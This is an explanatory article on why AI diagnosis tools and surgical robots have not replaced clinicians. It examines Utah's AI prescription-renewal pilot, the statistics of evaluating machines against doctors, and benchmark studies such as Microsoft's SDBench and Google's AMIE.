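# Automating medical diagnosis and surgery: why AI and robots have not replaced clinicians in routine work

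## Why routine clinical work looks automatable

Medical automation means using software or machines to do work that doctors, nurses and other clinicians would otherwise do. Automated diagnosis usually uses an artificial intelligence (AI) program that takes a scan, an eye photograph or a written account of a patient and returns a likely finding. Automation in surgery uses robots, although those in ordinary use today copy the hand movements of a surgeon at a console and make no decisions.

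Predictions that such machines would reduce the number of doctors go back at least ten years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, within five years. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists at some of their work, but the number of radiologists is still growing. Much the same has happened in parts of medicine that look even more repetitive, such as treating sore throats and repairing hernias.

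### A visit and an operation, step by step

Primary care is the care patients reach first, through a family doctor, general practitioner or nurse practitioner. A 58-year-old man might come in with a cough that has lasted four weeks. The doctor first takes a *history*, asking when the cough started, whether he smokes or has lost weight, and which medicines he takes. In the *examination*, the doctor listens to his chest and measures his temperature and blood oxygen. The doctor may order *tests*, such as a chest X-ray. The *diagnosis* is a judgment about the most likely cause and the causes too dangerous to miss. Here the most likely cause is an infection that is slow to clear, but a dry cough can also come from lung cancer or some common blood pressure tablets. *Treatment* might be a prescription, a different blood pressure tablet or only reassurance. In the *follow-up*, the doctor checks the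 diagnosis by reading the X-ray report and telling the man to come back if he is still coughing in three weeks.

An operation has its own sequence of steps, as in gallbladder removal, one of the most common operations. In *planning*, the surgeon studies the scans and decides whether to operate, and an anesthetist judges whether the patient can safely have anesthesia. For *access*, the surgeon usually makes a few small cuts for a camera and long, thin instruments. During *dissection*, the surgeon frees the gallbladder from the liver and finds, clips and cuts the duct and artery that connect it to the rest of the body. The worst mistakes happen in this step, because the main bile duct runs close by and can look very similar to the duct the surgeon means to cut. In *closure*, the surgeon takes out the gallbladder, checks for bleeding and stitches the wounds. *Aftercare* is mostly the work of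 nurses and ward doctors, who treat pain, watch for infection or leaking bile and decide when the patient can go home.

A *task* is one piece of this work, such as reading a scan or stitching a wound. A *job* is the set of tasks that one person does for a living. The man's visit involved perhaps ten tasks. If software takes over two of them, such as writing the note and drafting the prescription, the doctor still does the other eight.

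### The argument that clinicians should be disappearing

The case for expecting replacement has four premises.

1. Much of primary care and surgery consists of the same tasks, repeated.
2. Engineers can automate tasks that people repeat.
3. Machines now do these tasks about as well as clinicians.
4. A machine that does a task as well as a person, and for less money, displaces the people who did it.

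If all four premises are true, clinicians should be disappearing, starting with those whose work is most repetitive. They aren't, so either at least one premise is false or all four became true too recently for clinics and hospitals to have caught up. The second explanation is plausible, since few people would have defended premise 3 for most clinical tasks five years ago.

Officials and doctors lend support to premises 1 and 2, on repetition and automation. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which lets the company Doctronic try out software that renews prescriptions, officials describe renewals as routine, repetitive work that a clinic can safely delegate to AI. In the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest body representing US doctors, 70% of those who answered a question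 about how AI might affect their wellbeing expected it to take over or replace some clinical tasks. The premises are weakest in relying on work being "repeated", because a complaint that turns up every day can still hide the odd case that needs different handling, as the cough does. The section "What makes a clinical task routine" discusses whether anyone can specify the right handling in advance, odd cases included, or whether a program can learn it from examples.

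The boldest recent statement of premise 3, that machines match clinicians, came in August 2026 in *JAMA*, the AMA's own journal. In an opinion piece, the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his coauthors argued that AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information from the patient, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported that they expected AI to be ready by 2030 to outperform doctors and work without them in some medical workflows, perhaps many. Their list covers nearly every step of the primary care visit, but it leaves out the physical examination and includes at most the planning of an operation. They were writing about cognitive tasks, so the argument for replacing surgeons needs separate evidence about robots.

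Even for the cognitive tasks, the strength of the evidence varies widely. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a *BMJ* journal, describes studies in which AI working alone did better on hard reasoning problems than doctors using the same AI. The article also likens such studies to licensing exams, which isolate reasoning from the rest of practice. In a typical written case, somebody has already taken the history, done the examination and left out irrelevant details. Doing well on written cases is therefore evidence of skill at diagnosis, but much weaker evidence of skill at the steps before it. "How well AI diagnoses test cases" covers the written cases, and "What happens when AI advises on real patients" covers the harder test in the clinic. "AI that reads medical images" covers scans. The evidence on surgery is in "What surgical robots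 do and what trials show" and "Robots that operate without a surgeon's hands".

Doctors' representatives dispute premise 4, that an equally good and cheaper machine displaces people. In a framework published the same week as the *JAMA* piece, the AMA argued that individual tasks will change with technology while the physician's responsibilities stay "remarkably stable". Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens he did not think that simply performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. The AMA has an obvious interest in that view, and Whyte's argument is partly a matter of definition, since no machine can ever take over medicine if medicine is defined as what doctors do. A better argument, which can be checked against employment figures, is that a job is a bundle of tasks, and a person who loses two out of ten usually fills the time with the other eight or with more patients.

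The *JAMA* article called for new arrangements on workflow, liability, regulation, payment and medical education, which would be unnecessary if good performance alone were enough to displace clinicians. The section "Licences, device approval, liability and payment" covers those barriers, and "Why the demand for clinicians has not fallen" covers the economics. "Whether a doctor should check the AI" bears on premises 3 and 4 together. There is a medical reason to keep the doctor if the doctor's review improves the result, but not if it makes the result worse, as the *JAMA* article suggests it may.

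### Where things stand in December 2026

Much of the current debate is about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text and can hold a conversation and reason about a written case. ChatGPT is the best known. But whether AI of any kind can replace clinicians depends mostly on whether a clinician reviews its output for each case before it affects the patient. The output of *assistive AI* gets this review, while the output of *autonomous AI* takes effect without it. Suppose a program sorts 100 mammograms (breast X-rays). If a radiologist then reads all 100, the program is assistive. If it reports 40 as normal and a radiologist reads only the other 60, it is autonomous for the 40 and assistive for the 60. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, adds a legal condition, that the maker of an autonomous system takes on the medical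 liability. The definition here covers only review, because in practice the absence of review and the maker's liability do not always go together.

AI is now a common aid to doctors, but it acts without review of each case only in narrow uses. More than 65% of US physicians use it daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work, according to a report from the doctors' network Doximity (Hughes, *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*, August 2026). In another survey, many doctors said they used AI to make clinical decisions but worried about its accuracy (Vaidya, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, November 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved three autonomous systems that look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye from diabetes, but *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cautions that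 clearance does not guarantee readiness for real clinics. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara won European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). Utah has authorized software to renew some existing prescriptions, though a physician reviews every refill in the first phase, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

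The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) put the share of physicians using AI in their practices at 81%, up from 38% in 2023. The 81% includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered, so the better figure is the 72% who had built at least one AI tool into their work. That figure comes from 1,342 doctors who answered the question in January and February 2026. Taking part was voluntary, so doctors enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer.

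How those doctors used AI matters more for the replacement argument than how many used it. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), billing and visit documentation (28%), and chart summaries (28%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Most of these uses are paperwork around the visit. Few patients would think of writing notes as the doctor's job, and a doctor who hands it over may well have more time for the rest of the work.

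The autonomous systems act alone on only part of a clinician's job, and people have tightly limited the decisions left to them. Vara's software is allowed to decide only that a mammogram is clearly normal, and every other mammogram goes to a radiologist. If safety measures at a screening site drift outside set limits, a monitoring system can halt the autonomous reading there and send all the images back to radiologists. An app from the company UpDoc talks with diabetic patients about adjusting their insulin, and UpDoc describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with an LLM that patients talk to directly. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the LLM only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's own doctor.

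### How studies measure whether a machine is as good

Studies can use several measures to judge whether a program performs "about as well as clinicians". Two of them describe how well a test, a program or a doctor separates the sick from the healthy. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick people whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it clears. If 1,000 people are screened and 10 have the disease, a program with 90% sensitivity flags 9 of the 10 and misses one. If its specificity is also 90%, it clears 891 of the 990 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 99. Only 9 of the 108 people it flags, or one in twelve, are sick. When a disease is uncommon, even a test with high sensitivity and specificity can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

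The two measures also trade off against each other. A program that flagged everybody would have 100% sensitivity but be useless. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), an article in a radiology journal, reports that ChestLink, an AI system for chest X-rays, has 99.9% sensitivity in screening, which means it misses about one abnormal case in a thousand. How much work it could save a radiologist also depends on how many normal X-rays it clears.

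Neither measure shows whether patients end up better off. The strongest design for testing that is the *randomized trial*, in which researchers assign patients to groups by chance, for example 100 to care with AI and 100 to care without it. Without random assignment, the clinics that choose to use AI might also be richer or have healthier patients, which could explain a difference in results.

Trials often report their results as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. Suppose 20 of 100 patients diagnosed using AI received a wrong diagnosis, compared with 25 of 100 diagnosed without it. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, with AI and 25/75, or 0.33, without it, so the odds ratio is 0.25/0.33, or 0.75. A value below 1 means fewer wrong diagnoses with AI, and a value of 1 means no difference. When an event is common, an odds ratio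 makes an effect look somewhat larger than a comparison of percentages does. Here the share of wrong diagnoses fell by a fifth, from 25% to 20%, while the odds fell by a quarter.

Chance alone could produce a gap of five patients. A *confidence interval* is a range around the result that shows how much chance could have affected it. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For an odds ratio, they usually take its natural logarithm, add and subtract 1.96 times the square root of 1/20 + 1/80 + 1/25 + 1/75 (one term for each of the four counts), and convert back. In the example, the interval runs from 0.38 to 1.46. It includes 1, so AI may have made no difference, or even made diagnosis worse. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 0.61 and 0.93, which is decent evidence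 of a benefit. Small trials of AI or robots against clinicians often find "no significant difference", which readers easily mistake for evidence that the two are equally good. An interval from 0.38 to 1.46 is compatible with equality, but also with a machine that cuts the odds of error by more than half or raises them by nearly half.

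## What makes a clinical task routine

The claims that clinical work is repetitive and that engineers can automate repetitive work both depend on the word "routine", which people use for four different properties of a task. A task is *frequent* if people do it often. It is *specifiable* if someone can set out in advance what to do in every case, including unusual ones. It is *checkable* if a person or an instrument can soon determine whether the work was right. It is *low-stakes* if a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse.

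A *routine task* is one whose correct handling, including the exceptions, someone can specify in advance or a program can learn from examples. An *exception* is a case that looks like the usual one but needs different handling. Taking a blood pressure reading is routine in this sense. It is also frequent and easy to check, and a mistake usually does little harm. Deciding whether a feverish child can go home is frequent too, but it has none of the other properties. A family doctor may do it several times a day in winter, but the rare child with meningitis can look much like the others at first, and the doctor may learn of the mistake too late. How easily a task can be checked and how much harm a mistake would do matter more for whether anyone should let a machine do it alone than for whether it is routine.

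### Rules that people can and cannot write down

Economists define routine more strictly than doctors or officials do. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as in bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. They classed medical diagnosis as nonroutine, along with legal writing and managing people, and expected computers to help the people who did such work. In their data on US jobs from 1960 to 1998, industries that adopted computers faster also shifted more of their labor from routine to nonroutine tasks, which fitted their theory.

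On this definition, engineers can automate repeated tasks whose rules somebody knows, but often nobody knows them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described a medical student who attends a course on chest X-rays and at first sees only the heart, the ribs and some spidery blotches, while the experts discuss features that seem invented. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student starts to see the lungs. Nobody has given the student a list of rules, and the experts probably couldn't write one.

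Learning from examples gets around much of this problem because no one has to state the rule. Engineers give a program several hundred thousand X-rays, each labeled with a diagnosis, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the diagnoses. Software now reads scans well this way, though the economists had listed the task as nonroutine. They had listed truck driving too, and driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several cities.

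Exceptions remain a problem for programs that learn from patient data, because the data contain few examples of them. If a program learns from 200,000 patients and one in 20,000 has some rare condition, the data will include about ten examples. The program could never diagnose the condition and still be right about it for 99.995% of patients. Engineers can collect more examples, but only once they know to look for the condition. The program will also learn doctors' oversights if the diagnoses in its data record what busy doctors did.

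Large language models are better placed to learn about rare conditions, because they train on textbooks, which give those conditions far more space than their frequency justifies. But a model trained on descriptions of an exception may still miss it in a particular patient if it never receives the fact that makes the case exceptional. For example, the patient may forget to mention a kidney test or not know that the result matters. For LLMs, this missing information is probably a bigger problem than too little training on rare conditions, and more training data won't solve it.

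### Clinical tasks that machines already do

Machines took over some clinical tasks long before the current wave of AI. Laboratory technicians used to count blood cells by eye under a microscope. In 1953 the American engineer Wallace Coulter patented a counter that pulls cells through a tiny hole one at a time and detects each as a brief change in an electric current. Its successors now do the counting, and many laboratories let software release an ordinary result without a technician looking at it. The software checks that the result meets written rules, such as falling within set limits and roughly agreeing with the patient's last one. A result that breaks a rule goes to a technician, who may look at the blood under a microscope.

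Computer reading of the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, also dates back decades. Most ECG machines print a suggested interpretation at the top of the page. Shah and Rubin (2007) checked about 2,100 of these readings and found that the software was right about 95% of the time when the heart was in its normal rhythm, but only a little over half the time when it wasn't. Overall accuracy looked respectable because most tracings show a normal rhythm. The software did worst on the patients for whom the ECG mattered most, and doctors still confirm the readings.

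Self-adjusting insulin pumps have come closest to working without human input. The FDA approved the first in 2016. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and a formula raises or lowers the background flow of insulin. Most systems still require the wearer to enter meals.

| Task | Frequent | Specifiable | Checkable | Cheap to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting blood cells | Yes | Yes, with rules that pick out odd samples | Yes, by repeating the test or running a sample of known value | Not always |
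| Reading an ECG | Yes | For a normal rhythm; much less for others | Yes, a doctor can reread the same tracing | No, a missed heart attack can kill |
| Adjusting background insulin | Yes | Yes, by formula | Yes, at the next sensor reading | One adjustment, yes; a run of bad ones, no |
| Renewing a prescription | Yes | For most patients | Slowly, and sometimes never | Depends on the drug |

Too much insulin can kill, yet regulators let insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically while the wearer sleeps. They can do so because the next glucose reading arrives in five minutes and the pump can correct the dose. Quick checking seems to have made up for the danger of an error. Errors in renewing a prescription are less dangerous for most drugs, but they take much longer to detect.

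### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing an existing prescription is among the most repetitive work doctors do, and Medical Economics (2026) called it one of medicine's "most routine tasks". Renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Utah waived the rules that would have barred software from handling prescriptions so that Doctronic's AI could try renewing them, as Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported.

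The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and looks the prescription up in Surescripts, a national network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If the network shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the software works through eight checks:

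1. the drug, dose and schedule
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. new side effects
5. interactions with other medicines and supplements
6. recent illnesses and overdue blood tests
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

The AI then applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it to a physician, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point.

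The agreement loosens supervision in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterward. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The system is therefore assistive in the first phase and autonomous from the second.

#### Does each refill need reassessment?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter of April 20, writing that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. It warned that without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board, which had heard about the pilot only after the launch, asked the state to suspend it immediately. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists,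 added that a refill request can alert a doctor that a patient is getting worse. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) likewise argued that renewal is not merely an administrative task.

State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they pointed out that a physician was reviewing every refill and that the software has to carry out a full assessment in every phase. The physician's review is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't support the later phases, which are meant to do without it. With their second point, the officials concede that refills need reassessment and propose that software do it.

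The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made a fuller case two weeks later, in a memorandum of May 6, arguing that ordinary renewals already get little scrutiny. In many practices, a covering clinician approves a queue of requests with "limited individualized review" of recent tests or changes in health. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, may already give a patient an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. The office admitted that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, which is a serious gap because its whole comparison depends on them.

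The board and the office disagree partly because the board was describing what ought to happen, while the office was describing what usually happens. If a tired clinician approves 60 requests in a lunch break, eight sets of questions from a machine may well catch more problems. But the clinician can open the patient's record and may remember the patient, whereas Doctronic's software starts from the Surescripts list and whatever the patient types. In its memorandum, the office acknowledges that this information can omit a new diagnosis of kidney disease, which matters for the diabetes drug metformin; a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking a common type of antidepressant; or a recent pregnancy. It also acknowledges that a full record helps most with long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. Its remedy was only to require Doctronic to urge patients to share their records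 or take a free video visit, and to note the reason if they declined.

#### The drugs on the list

The agreement's formulary, the list of drugs the software may renew, has 192 entries. They range from vitamin E, melatonin and an allergy pill to blood thinners, steroids and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. The office's memorandum says the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short antibiotic courses and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because the list includes levothyroxine, the standard thyroid hormone, and doctors normally check its dose with a blood test about once a year.

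Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and in May the office proposed new limits:

- **Flecainide** would come off the list, along with similar heart rhythm drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent blood clots, would need questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before each refill, with any "yes" going to a physician. Patients would also need current blood tests on file, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that.
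- **Steroids** such as prednisone would need a physician visit at day 60 and every quarter for long-term users. The software could never renew a short course on its own.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug that can upset the body's salts, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah later prepared for the medical board, reports that one drug, presumably flecainide, has come off the list and that the state has clarified the process for certain others. With each change, an exception that a pharmacist or cardiologist knew became a written rule. Making a task routine consists mostly of this slow work. It also keeps a physician involved for the drugs where a mistake would do the most harm.

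#### What the first five months showed

The state published a data sheet on the first phase in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as overdue blood tests, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of the cases where the software recommended it, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported.

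The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had declined to approve, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. The second physician approved 6 of every 100 cases after the first had held back. If the two physicians are interchangeable, the second would also have held back on about 6 of the 91 cases that the first approved, and both would have approved only about 85 of every 100. The fairest summary is that one physician approved 91% of cases, at least one of the two approved 97%, and both would have approved an estimated 85%.

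By the same calculation, two such physicians would agree with each other in about 88 cases out of 100 (85 where both approve and 3 where neither does), which is no better than the 91% agreement between physician and software. The state also claims in its slides that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. The software may therefore be about as good as a comparison with physicians can show.

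But this measure has flaws. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they usually couldn't see facts it had failed to elicit. An independent review now under way should help with the conflict of interest but may not reveal the missing facts. The sample was also small. If the software's true rate of dangerous renewals were 1.2%, a group of 250 patients, the size of phase one, would still have none about one time in 20. By the same reasoning, 1,250 patients without an error would rule out only rates above about one in 400.

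The software did not approve 28% of the requests. Physicians agreed with it in 69% of those cases and found it overly cautious in the other 31%. They therefore thought that about 193 of every 1,000 requests needed a doctor's attention first, nearly a fifth of a task widely considered routine. The share could be a good deal lower in an ordinary practice, because people who use an online refill service may be unusual, since some have no regular doctor and are behind on their tests.

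About three months in, the Utah Department of Commerce had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between the software and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, but outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses. The department had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

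Seven months after its launch, Utah's Doctronic pilot was still in phase one, but the state approved three more pilots in October. One of them covers first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Choosing a first treatment differs from continuing an old one because no earlier clinician has already made the diagnosis. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, noted that the new pilots could eventually run without human review. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, had warned of this kind of gradual expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, although she considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low risk.

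### The arithmetic of exceptions

High agreement can hide a large number of mistakes if the task is common enough. Suppose that 1% of renewals need a change, because the dose is now wrong or the patient should stop the drug, and that the software catches 90% of those. It misses the other 10%:

$$0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.001$$

So one renewal in 1,000 would be approved wrongly, and the software would be right 99.9% of the time. A program that approved everything without asking any questions would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy barely distinguishes a careful system from a useless one. The share of exceptions the software catches is a more useful measure, but Utah hasn't published it. To measure that share, physicians would first have to find the exceptions without relying on the software's own notes, for instance by checking a sample of patients against their full records.

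Sampling in phase three would catch only a few of these errors. If physicians reviewed 5% of a million renewals, their sample would include about 50 of the 1,000 wrong ones, and the other 950 would be missed unless a pharmacist or the patient caught them. A monthly sample can't protect individual patients, but it is a decent way to spot recurring faults, which matters because software tends to make the same mistake with every patient of the same kind.

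Whether it is acceptable for software to miss 1,000 exceptions in a million cases depends partly on how often clinicians miss them. If a clinician working through a queue catches only half the exceptions, 5,000 in a million go through wrongly, five times as many as the software misses. The board's members would presumably say that a good doctor catches nearly all of them, but no one has the data to settle the question.

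The other is the harm caused by refusing. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets because a cautious program sent the request to a busy doctor has also suffered an error, which the 1,000 doesn't include.

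### Drawing blood in a booth

Renewing a prescription only requires processing information. Some physical tasks that people find much easier are harder for machines. In November 2023 Forward, a San Francisco primary care company, announced the CarePod, an automated booth for places like malls and offices. Patients would answer questions on a screen and have their blood drawn and other measurements taken without a nurse in the booth, and doctors would review the results remotely. Forward raised $100 million for the plan and closed a year later, having opened only a handful of booths. Business Insider reported that the blood draws often failed.

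Drawing blood is frequent and its success is easy to check, and a failed attempt usually causes only a bruise. But nobody can write down the rules for doing it. A phlebotomist, the technician who takes blood, feels for a vein that may be deep, scarred or likely to roll away from the needle, and adjusts when the patient flinches. This skill is an example of what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Examples for training a robot are also harder to get than X-rays, because hospitals have stored millions of scans but no record of what phlebotomists feel.

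Forward's failure was partly commercial, and it doesn't show that machines can't take blood. The Dutch company Vitestro has built a robot that finds a vein with infrared light and ultrasound and inserts the needle by itself. Using images instead of touch makes the task more like reading a scan, but a person still has to help patients who faint.

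## How well AI diagnoses test cases

The argument for replacement assumes that machines now do clinical work about as well as clinicians. The best evidence for this comes from *test cases*, the written patient cases that researchers use to examine doctors or AI. Computers did well on these long before large language models existed. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that identified the likely bacteria in blood infections and meningitis and recommended antibiotics.

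MYCIN used several hundred rules that its builders wrote with infection specialists. Under one rule, round, Gram-positive bacteria that grow in chains are probably streptococci, with a certainty of 0.7 out of 1. The program worked backward from the question of which organisms needed treatment, asking the doctor for each fact that a rule required. It then looked for the smallest set of drugs that would work against all the likely organisms.

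In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu and colleagues gave MYCIN ten real cases of meningitis. Five infection specialists from the Stanford faculty chose treatments for the same patients. Eight specialists from elsewhere then judged the prescriptions without knowing who or what had chosen them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the Stanford specialists. The judges rejected more than a third of even the best specialist's choices, so the scores reflect disagreement among experts as well as mistakes. The same problem affects many later tests in which doctors grade the answers.

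No hospital used MYCIN routinely. It ran on a large research computer, and a consultation could take half an hour because someone had to type in facts from paper records. Specialists would have had to keep the rules up to date, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a bad recommendation. Higher test scores would not have solved these problems. LLMs can read a patient's record, which removes most of the typing, but who is responsible for their mistakes is still unsettled.

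### Microsoft's test of step-by-step diagnosis

Most test cases since then have supplied all the facts at once, often with a list of possible answers, and AI systems now get close to full marks on them. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, told Reuters, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). His team built a harder test, SDBench (Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark), and published the results in *Science* in October 2026.

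The hard part of SDBench consists of 304 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. They come from a long-running series in which hospital experts reason through a puzzling patient whose diagnosis has since become clear. Each case runs as follows:

1. The doctor or AI reads a short opening summary of the patient.
2. In each round, the doctor or AI can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.
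3. A second AI model, the *gatekeeper*, has the full case report and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the real doctors never ordered the test in question, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because a blank would give away that the test was a dead end.
4. The software adds up the estimated cost of the doctor's visits and the tests, at US prices.
5. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and grades it.

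Microsoft's system for these cases, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases and updates it after each finding. Another picks the tests that would best separate the leading candidates. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do, and a fifth checks that the orders make sense. After this debate, the panel asks a question, orders a test or, if it is confident enough, gives its diagnosis.

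In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something on the ward. It asked about hand sanitizer, and the simulated patient admitted drinking it. One set of blood tests confirmed the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

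#### Results, and the conditions the doctors worked under

MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Generalist physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On the published study's more typical cases, which came from emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

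The first version of the study, which Microsoft released in 2025, tested the doctors under harder conditions. Its 21 physicians, 17 of them in primary care, had a median of 12 years' experience. The researchers barred them from using search engines or any other outside source, mainly because the published cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. The doctors typed their questions into a chat window, never learned whether their diagnoses were right, and were told to complete as many cases as possible. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and averaged 20% accuracy, with the best doctor reaching 41%.

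The published version addressed the most obvious objection by letting doctors look things up. Doctors with references scored 14 points higher than those without, but still 47 points below the AI. The ban on references therefore explains some, but far from all, of the original gap.

Two other conditions matter more for interpreting the result. Microsoft compared the system with individual generalists, who would normally refer these patients to a specialist, which scores nothing on this test. A hospital team would surely do better than 36%, though nobody has measured by how much. The doctors also had to work by typing to a computer, and 47% looks low for ordinary emergency cases, which suggests that the format lowered their scores. The emergency result is still more relevant to replacement, since generalists are expected to diagnose those patients.

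In the 2025 version, o3 alone was right in 78.6% of the hard cases, and adding the panel of simulated doctors raised that only to 81.9%. The panel mostly saved money, cutting the average cost of a case from $7,850 to $4,735. A version with a budget spent $2,396 and was still right about 80% of the time, while the human doctors spent $2,963. Running the AI cost around 15 cents a case, so almost all the expense in this study came from the tests ordered. A machine that replaced the doctor's thinking but ordered tests freely could easily make care more expensive.

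### AMIE and the patient actors

SDBench replaces the patient with a gatekeeper that answers precisely. Google tested conversation more directly with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an LLM it trained partly on simulated consultations. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, Tu and colleagues (2025) copied the format of a standard exam in which medical students interview actors playing patients.

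The study used 159 scenarios and 20 primary care physicians. For each scenario, an actor had two consultations by text chat, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Afterward AMIE and the physician each gave a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and proposed next steps. Specialist physicians then rated the conversations and the answers, and the actors rated their experience.

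AMIE listed the right condition first in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the physicians, according to tables accompanying *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*. It had the right condition among its first three in 90% of cases, compared with 76% for the physicians. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26, including several for politeness and empathy.

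Text chat put the physicians at a disadvantage, since few of them consult that way and a program can write a long, considerate reply in seconds. This probably explains much of AMIE's advantage in the ratings for manner. It is a less likely explanation for AMIE's more accurate diagnoses, which were about as accurate when the researchers gave it transcripts of the physicians' conversations instead of its own. AMIE seems to have been no better than the physicians at asking questions, but better at working out what the answers meant.

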